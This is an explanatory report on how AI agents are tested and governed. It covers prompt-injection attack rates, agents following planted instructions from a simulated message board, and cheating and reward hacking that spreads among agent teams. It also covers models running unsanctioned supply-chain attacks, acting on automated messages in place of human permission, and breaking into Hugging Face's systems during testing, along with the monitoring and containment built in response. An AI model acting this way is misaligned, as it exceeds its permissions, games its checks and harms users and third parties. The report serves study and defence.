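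In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user tries to make the agent act outside its scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message tells the agent to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives the request and the emails as text in the same input, and it may follow the stranger's instruction as though the user had written it. To test for this, researchers plant such instructions in emails, web pages or files and check whether the agent carries them out. They should also check that it still writes the summary, since an agent that ignored all email would resist this attack but fail to do what the user asked.

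In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The risk from a single email is small, but attackers can easily try again and need to succeed only once.

If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is a form of pass@k, while the user's safety depends on pass^k because the agent has to resist every attempt.

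Gray Swan tested repeated attempts using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions in early 2026. The tasks involved coding, using a computer and calling other tools, and the attacks used planted instructions to try to cause harms such as data theft or unauthorized payments. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

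As with the success rates of agents A and B, an average of 8.5% could mean that every scenario has about a 0.6% chance of failing at each attempt, or that a few fail almost every time and the rest never do. The second is worse because an attacker who discovers a weak scenario can use it against every customer. A tester can distinguish the two by comparing the share of scenarios that fail on the first attempt with the share that fail within 15. If the two rates are close, a few weak scenarios probably account for most of the failures, and the developer knows which ones to fix.

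The 8.5% may also understate the danger from a determined attacker, because competitors wrote these attacks months before Astra's release and couldn't adapt them to it. Restricting permissions also helps against such an attacker, since an agent that can't send email can't forward the invoices, however persuasive the planted text is.

Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in which they would find a simulated message board, with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol posted on the board in 84% of runs and did what the posts asked in 52%. Astra posted in 27% of runs and never complied. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol posted about as often as Astra but complied in 11% of runs. Measuring only whether agents posted messages would have missed this difference between Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

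### Results from outside testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was less favourable about Astra, reporting in September 2026 that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The agent had a difficult cybersecurity exercise to solve, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. Other language models simulated all the responses, so no real project was harmed.

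According to OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission first (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. This is a serious weakness in any safeguard that depends on the agent asking for permission. A harness can prevent the agent from going ahead by holding the action until a person approves.

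OpenAI's closest test produced no violations. It gave models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and placed two other services nearby that they weren't permitted to attack. OpenAI modeled the test on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, whereas AISI based its simulation on attacks against open-source projects. OpenAI says that it didn't build training tasks to match the test, but that its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in general. A model may learn from this training to leave nearby services alone without learning to show the same restraint on the internet.

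Astra's greater ability could also help explain why it did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's tests. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and an older model may never have got far enough to count as attempting one. If so, Astra could be more obedient in most situations and still commit this violation more often.

OpenAI can draw on its users' past tasks and its internal safeguards, and it has plenty of time, while Apollo had three days. But a developer tends to test for failures it already knows about and has tried to fix. An outside group is more likely to test for other failures, so its results are a better check on whether the fixes work beyond the cases the developer tested. Neither set of tests is a random sample of what customers will ask for, so an average of the two results would be meaningless.

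AISI's results for Astra came from simulations, but earlier models have taken unsanctioned actions outside simulations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a July exercise that AISI ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

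Explicit instructions reduced Astra's violations by a factor of 30, but other tests suggest that developers shouldn't expect as large a reduction from every model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, though chance may explain some of those increases because each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions.

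Cheating can also inflate capability scores, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. 茄子 reports that, by this definition, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 cybersecurity runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. That difference could easily be due to chance, so OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on this measure before Astra.

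Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of companies' models launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, with results averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one in OpenAI's workplace tests, cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists further results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

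Differences this large should matter to anyone choosing a model, but they are hard to find in system cards, where developers mostly compare a model with its own predecessors. Gray Swan also keeps its test tasks private. The very low scores need more careful interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% average could mean that it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The 25 scenarios also cover few of the situations an agent will meet. Even if they were a random sample of real work and a model never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of situations in which it cheats would be about 11%.

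Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat, 94% cheated too when the teammate's work had been accepted, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer releasing agents that share their work therefore has to test them together, and should include runs in which one agent has already broken the rules.

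## Testing standards, outside audits and legal duties

A developer that tests its own agent usually chooses the tasks, decides what counts as a failure and sets the pass mark, sometimes after seeing the results. A standard would fix all three before testing, so any two agents that passed would have met the same requirements.

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A usable standard for agents would have to be more specific, setting out the exact product version, the permitted tasks, the operational profile, the number of runs, the severity of each kind of failure, the pass mark, the confidence level, the tester's independence and the events that trigger a retest. Omitting any of these leaves a loophole. For example, a developer could pass by testing on easy tasks if the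 standard doesn't specify the operational profile, or use an old model's certificate for a new one if it doesn't specify the version.

### A standard for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and wants an agent to handle them. A complete standard might look like this:

| What the standard fixes | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Product version | The model, harness, standing instructions, tools and refund policy on a stated date |
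| Permitted tasks | Refunds of up to $200, paid to the card used for the order; all other cases go to staff |
| Operational profile | A random sample of the past three months' requests, of which 8% are invalid claims |
| Severe failures | Paying money the shop doesn't owe, or revealing a customer's details to someone else |
| Moderate failures | Refusing or underpaying a valid claim, or falsely reporting a payment |
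| Minor failures | Passing staff a case the agent could have settled |
| Pass marks | Fewer than 1 severe failure in 1,000 requests, 1 moderate failure in 100 and 1 minor failure in 10 |
| Confidence level | 95% for each pass mark |
| Number of runs | 4,742 different requests, with at most 1 severe, 35 moderate and 439 minor failures |
| Tester | An outside firm that draws the requests itself, earns the same fee whatever the result, and registers every attempt in advance |
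| Retest | After any change to the listed version, a shift in the mix of requests, or 16 severe failures in one month |

The pass mark for severe failures depends on what the shop can afford. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop would have ten severe failures a month. If its payment service enforces the $200 limit, wrong refunds would cost at most $2,000 a month. A leak of personal data could cost far more, so the shop might set a stricter pass mark for leaks or, more simply, give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving.

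An overall limit can hide a weakness in a small group of requests. If all the severe failures involved invalid claims, an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean the agent paid 1 in 80 of those claims. To show that it pays fewer than 1 in 100, the tester needs 473 invalid claims with at most one failure. The random sample would include about 379, so the tester would add about 94 more and count them only towards this limit. Fraudsters also won't stick to the usual mix of requests, because one who finds a wording that works will use it again. The standard therefore needs a separate test with repeated attacks.

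It should also check that customers with the same claim get the same answer. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The tester could run 200 of the shop's requests five times each. If at most four had mixed results, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its requests would get mixed results in five attempts. This check is good at finding requests where the agent is about equally likely to give either answer, but it is weaker at finding rare errors. A request that goes wrong one time in ten would show mixed results in only 41% of such tests.

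Registering attempts in advance matters because a developer that keeps testing new versions will eventually pass by luck. The monthly trigger is set at 16 severe failures because, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a month with 16 or more would occur about once in 20 months. Such a month is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate has risen above the limit.

Most of the cost would be the human work of establishing the right answer to about 4,836 requests. At three minutes each, this would take one person 242 hours, or six weeks. The shop's past decisions are a useful starting point, but its staff make mistakes. The answer key must also treat some hand-offs to a person as correct. Pan and colleagues count handing off a case as reliable behaviour when a system recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion.

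### What NIST has published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that businesses may be slow to adopt agents unless they are confident that the agents are reliable. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on security and identity, but none of these tests whether agents do routine work reliably. The initiative's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), mentions security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. These would test agents' behaviour, but an agent that resists every attack could still make routine errors, such as miscalculating refunds.

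Much of the later work deals with permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers agents' identity, authentication and authorization, which establish which agent is making a request and what it may do. Such controls could keep a refund agent out of the payroll system, but they can't show whether it will make the right decision about a refund for a damaged kettle.

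The closest thing to a testing standard is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models and agents. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft doesn't say what test result is good enough. A companion document, AI 800-3, provides statistical methods. In it, NIST separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy", an estimate for the wider range of similar questions. The shop needs the second figure because it wants to know how the agent will perform with next month's customers.

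In August 2026 NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, in which an organization states its objectives, designs a test for its own circumstances, carries out the measurements and examines the evidence. A shop could use it to write the refund standard above, but would have to supply the failure definitions and pass marks.

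NIST runs one programme that tests models directly, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it announced in July 2026. The programme uses data that developers can't see, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. The first three tasks all involve image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results. The programme doesn't cover agents yet, but a hidden set of refund requests could be used to test them in the same way.

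In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current name for AI. The practices include limiting an agent's access, testing those limits before relying on them, running drills, working with outside auditors, and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident. An organization could follow most of them without measuring how often its agent makes mistakes.

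The three agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Unauthorized financial transactions can qualify. A refund that is $30 too high because the agent misread a receipt is unlikely to qualify, although customers may encounter this kind of failure far more often.

NIST's November publications are also about risks other than ordinary unreliability. NIST (2026) announced a draft that supplies a common vocabulary for attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) comes closer to ordinary unreliability, since it includes harm from malfunctions and unintended actions.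 It reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants and lists future work, such as sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### Princeton's advice to the government

The Princeton researchers who designed the twelve reliability measures sent NIST two sets of recommendations in March 2026. They asked NIST to standardize the kinds of tests those measures are based on, check the quality of benchmarks, and publish guidance for particular uses, much as IEC 61508 does for industrial control.

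Researchers at Princeton University recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from testing into live work. An agent that handles customers' money would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Companies should retest agents regularly, because model providers update their products often. They should also report and analyse incidents, as pilots and airline staff do through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The researchers consider the ability to undo an agent's actions especially important when it works without supervision.

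The second set of recommendations concerns NIST's draft AI 800-2, which treated the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement, and that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance. It also asks evaluators to report their worst results, how results varied on each task, and full records of the agent's actions.

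The researchers found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distorted the reliability scores, especially calibration, so a standard that uses a faulty key could reject an agent whose answers were correct. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if it is then marked wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

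The researchers have an interest in their own framework. Their submissions set a numerical threshold only for unsupervised work in critical settings and leave others to set thresholds for ordinary uses. Their case for repeated runs is still strong, because evaluators can't distinguish between two agents from single runs.

In March, the Princeton team told NIST that the draft of AI 800-2 needed to make reliability an objective in its own right. The comments were timely because other bodies were leaving guidance on agents to NIST. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover evaluations of agents. It says that agents raise further questions, including reliability, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and the Princeton team's paper.

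### ISO/IEC standards and certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are producing a series of documents on testing AI. In specification 42119-2, ISO (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems, with testers choosing tests based on each system's risks. The next part, which ISO (2026) has in final draft, covers ways to verify and validate a system, including mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. Another part, which ISO registered as a project in April 2025, will cover red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

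These documents help people test behaviour, but they cover all kinds of AI systems, from medical scanners to chatbots. The shop's tester can use them to plan the work, but somebody still has to decide how many wrong refunds are too many.

A company can also pay to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization. Auditors check whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and set up a process for correcting problems. Because they are checking procedures, a company can be certified even if its agent pays one in 20 invalid claims, as long as it has a suitable process for finding and dealing with such errors.

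AIUC-1 is a certificate specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Certification combines an audit of the applicant's policies and controls with outside technical tests, including tests for invented answers and unsafe tool calls. Testers must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. A shop considering a certified agent should ask which version the testers examined, how many runs they did and how many failed, because the certificate alone doesn't include this information. An insurer has a reason to care about failure rates because it pays for failures, but it can also protect itself by capping its payouts.

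### What developers disclose

Without a testing standard, a buyer has to rely on what the developer publishes, which is often very little. Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model inside it.

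These counts measure disclosure, so some of the other developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private, but a buyer can't tell which ones did. Even published results can lack details needed to check a claim about reliability. For example, OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs in its workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### Laws aimed at catastrophes

Several laws now require AI developers to assess risks, publish documents or submit to audits. Most of these laws concern disasters, so a developer could comply with them even if its agent made expensive mistakes every day.

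| Rule | Start | Main duties | Covers ordinary mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
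| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and consistent performance | Yes, for listed uses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Yes, for some kinds of harm |

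SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from human control. A refund agent that wrongly paid $200 to each of a million customers would lose $200 million, a fifth of the financial threshold, and the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database did far less damage than that.

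When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the law requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, and a developer can satisfy much of the law by publishing and following a weak framework of its own.

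New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own safety framework. But the shop can learn about refunds from an audit only if the framework covers ordinary mistakes, and a framework written for catastrophic risk doesn't have to cover them.

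Some safeguards against catastrophe also help with everyday failures. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into another company's systems might also stop it from deleting a customer's files. But a developer could comply with these state laws without measuring how often its agent buys the wrong thing.

### Laws that reach everyday failures

The EU AI Act covers ordinary unreliability in uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Developers must ensure that these systems are appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. These requirements generally don't apply to an agent that decides whether to grant refunds.

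The act leaves the "appropriate level" to technical standards, which European standards bodies did not finish in time. Partly for this reason, EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Once the duties apply, the developer can carry out the required assessment without an outside body for most high-risk uses.

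The Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

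The directive lets people claim only for injury, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted data they don't use for professional purposes. A family whose agent deletes its photographs might therefore have a claim. A European in Geoffrey Fowler's position would not, because paying $31.43 for unwanted eggs is a purely financial loss. The owner of a business database like Lemkin's would not have a claim either, because the data is used for professional purposes. Both would have to rely on their contract, consumer law or national rules on negligence.

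Where the directive does apply, test records can become evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls. This gives developers a reason to retest after each update, although the directive doesn't require any particular test before release.

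A company that deploys an agent can also be liable under general law. Princeton's first submission to NIST cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a shop would be unwise to assume that it can disown its agent's promises. The shop may lose little in each case, and its contract with the agent's developer will largely determine whether it can recover the money.

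### The White House commitments

US companies have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government. On 29 September 2026, a group of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

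The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. If those standards only require a company to have a testing policy, an auditor may confirm that the policy exists without running the agent. If they require measured failure rates on realistic tasks, customers could learn something about the agent's reliability from the audit. The auditor's access matters just as much, because an outside firm can't estimate how often an agent makes unauthorized purchases if the developer chooses which records the firm sees.

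An outside auditor may also lack independence, because the company paying for the audit can choose a lenient firm or decline to renew a strict one's contract. Accounting has the same problem, and regulators respond by inspecting auditors and restricting what other work they may do for a client. An auditor of AI agents could reduce the pressure to be lenient by publishing its method before testing and the number of failed attempts afterward.

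### Whether a standard can keep up

The best argument for a fixed standard, which aviation has used for decades, is that it takes choices away from people who want the agent to pass. A developer that sets the pass mark before testing can't lower it later to meet a launch date. Buyers can compare products that went through the same test, and courts can judge a developer's care against the standard.

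But a standard often takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication, which is too slow to keep pace with agents, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra in about nine months. A test written for agents that handle one request at a time may miss what goes wrong when hundreds of them work together.

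Developers may also train their agents to pass the tests. If every refund test includes a customer with a missing receipt, an agent may learn to handle missing receipts well and improve little at anything else. Its score would then rise faster than its reliability. The score could also be inflated if the agent recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use.

Both problems are worse when a standard fixes the test questions. A standard can instead keep the same definition of a wrong refund, confidence level and requirement for an independent tester for years, while the tester draws new requests from recent records each time and keeps them private. The shop's agent would then be tested on this month's customers and products, and the developer couldn't train it on the answers. Scores would be harder to compare over time because a later batch may be more difficult,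 but the tester can correct for that by also running the old version of the agent on the new batch.

Frequent retesting would favour large developers, which can spread the cost over many customers. A small company that updates its agent every week can't pay for six weeks of grading each time. It could reserve the full test for new models and major changes, and rerun a smaller set of requests in between to look for large drops in reliability. If it tested 299 new requests and found no severe failures, it could show a severe failure rate below 1 in 100, ten times the original limit. To make up for the weaker evidence, the shop could lower the refund limit from $200 to $20 until the full test is complete, which would keep the maximum expected loss from wrong refunds the same.

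## How test results become a release decision

A test gives a developer a set of failure rates, and someone then has to decide whether they are low enough to release the agent. Two careful people can accept the same rates and still disagree about release because they apply different rules.

### Four decision rules

An absolute threshold is a limit fixed in advance, such as fewer than 1 severe failure in 1,000 tasks. A no-regression rule requires a new version to do at least as well as the one already in use. A rule of acceptable risk after safeguards requires the developer to estimate how much harm would remain once permissions, monitors and spending limits are in place. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

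Suppose the shop with the refund agent tests a new version in April and another in June, each on 10,000 different requests, or about a month's work for the agent. The shop's payment service rejects any refund above $200.

| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 15 (previous version: 30) | 4 (previous version: 15) |
| False reports of a payment | 50 (previous version: 70) | 80 (previous version: 50) |
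| Customer records the agent can open | All | Only those of the customer it is serving |
| Absolute threshold: under 1 wrong payment in 1,000 and 1 false report in 100, at 95% confidence | Fail | Pass |
| No regression on either measure | Pass | Fail |
| Acceptable risk after safeguards: wrong payments cost at most $5,000 a month | Pass | Pass |
| Safety case: evidence covers wrong payments, false reports and leaks of personal data | Fail | Pass |

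The absolute threshold blocks the April version, even though that version makes half as many wrong payments as the agent it would replace. While the shop waits for a better version, the old agent keeps making about 15 more wrong payments a month than the April version would. An absolute threshold makes more sense when the alternative to release is leaving the work to staff. The same threshold is also stricter on a harder test. OpenAI made its workplace tasks deliberately hard, so a 1% limit on them would be much stricter than a 1% limit on ordinary requests.

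The no-regression rule blocks the June version because of 30 extra false reports, even though wrong payments fell by almost three quarters. Applied strictly, the rule would also often block a version because of chance. If a developer tracks 20 measures and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. But if the rule allows small declines, they can add up. A failure rate that rises by 10% with each release more than doubles after eight releases, so a developer should also compare each version with a fixed starting point. New abilities have no earlier record to compare with. If an older model could never complete a supply-chain attack, its record is little help in deciding how often a stronger model should be allowed to try.

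Both versions meet the standard for acceptable risk. The April version's 15 wrong payments would cost at most $3,000, and even the 95% upper limit of about 23 would cost about $4,600. But this result depends on the $200 cap. A fraudster who splits one claim into ten could get $2,000, and the shop's estimate would not account for this if none of its past requests used that trick. The shop also decides how much risk is acceptable, but some of the harm, such as a leaked address, falls on its customers.

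To write a safety case, the shop would start with a broad claim, for example that the agent will cost less than $5,000 a month and won't show one customer's details to another. It would divide this into narrower claims and attach evidence to each: the test results, an inspection of the payment limit, and attempts to make the agent open the wrong record. A reviewer can then challenge any of them. The April version fails because the agent can open every record and the shop has no evidence about leaks.

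Safety cases fail when nobody thinks of a hazard, or when several claims rest on the same assumption. If one model both grades the tests and monitors the agent in use, a single blind spot weakens both protections. The people who write the case usually want the product released, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws that would invalidate the case.

Developers combine these rules. METR (2025) published sample text for company safety frameworks under the EU's AI Act, with separate headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for models that are "similarly safe or safer". METR said it didn't believe the sample text would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

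### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release its most capable models. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model has High capability if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

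At OpenAI, staff first test what the model can do and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

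The advisory group has limited independence because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, though it helps most if the board acts before release, since withdrawing a product doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

The safeguards report resembles a safety case. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works, estimates the remaining risk and states the limits of the evidence. If the harm would come from a misaligned model, staff might argue that the model follows instructions consistently, that monitors would catch a harmful action, or that the system's permissions make it impossible.

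The group's final test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. A number would be hard to verify, since no feasible test can confirm an extremely low rate of catastrophe. But OpenAI could publish narrower requirements, such as how often a monitor must catch a staged attack. Under the framework, staff must already choose an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish those thresholds.

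Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and had to inform the board. Both companies' documents therefore gave the chief executive, who also answers for revenue, a central role in the safety decision.

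Governments also sometimes try to influence a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with customers approved one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no outside body a veto. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

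### Harms too small for the framework

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A mistake like the one that left Geoffrey Fowler with unwanted eggs is far outside its scope. Even an agent that deleted company databases, at a cost of $500,000 each, would have to delete 400,000 of them to cause $200 billion in damage.

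OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety work, and the framework doesn't specify who approves a product with such flaws. For example, it doesn't specify who at OpenAI would block the release of an agent that orders the wrong groceries, or at what error rate.

The boundary is less clear for an agent with strong hacking skills. Ignoring an access restriction may cause a minor privacy breach when the agent is looking for a spreadsheet, but it could cause severe harm when the agent is working on a power company's network. OpenAI therefore has to consider everyday overreach when it judges whether such a model is safe enough to release, and events in the summer of 2026 gave it a concrete reason to.

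### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents develop working attacks on software flaws. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model was involved, and that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organizations during tests. OpenAI said that Astra, the model it was about to release, was not involved.

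A gate between testing and public release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during testing. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused work in its research clusters where models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

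OpenAI introduced stricter rules for the work that resumed. Untrusted code had to run in stronger isolation, and breaking through one barrier was no longer supposed to be enough to reach the internet. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

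Staff also had to be ready to stop a run. OpenAI aimed to alert them within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem. If they could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, and an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 more actions in that time. This monitoring may limit the damage from an attack, but preventing one depends mainly on isolation.

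### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

A developer that decides when a model crosses a threshold also controls when an obligation to halt development begins. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra while it was still strengthening its requirements. It could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only that it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI found the model to be Critical on 1 September, after experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser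 and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

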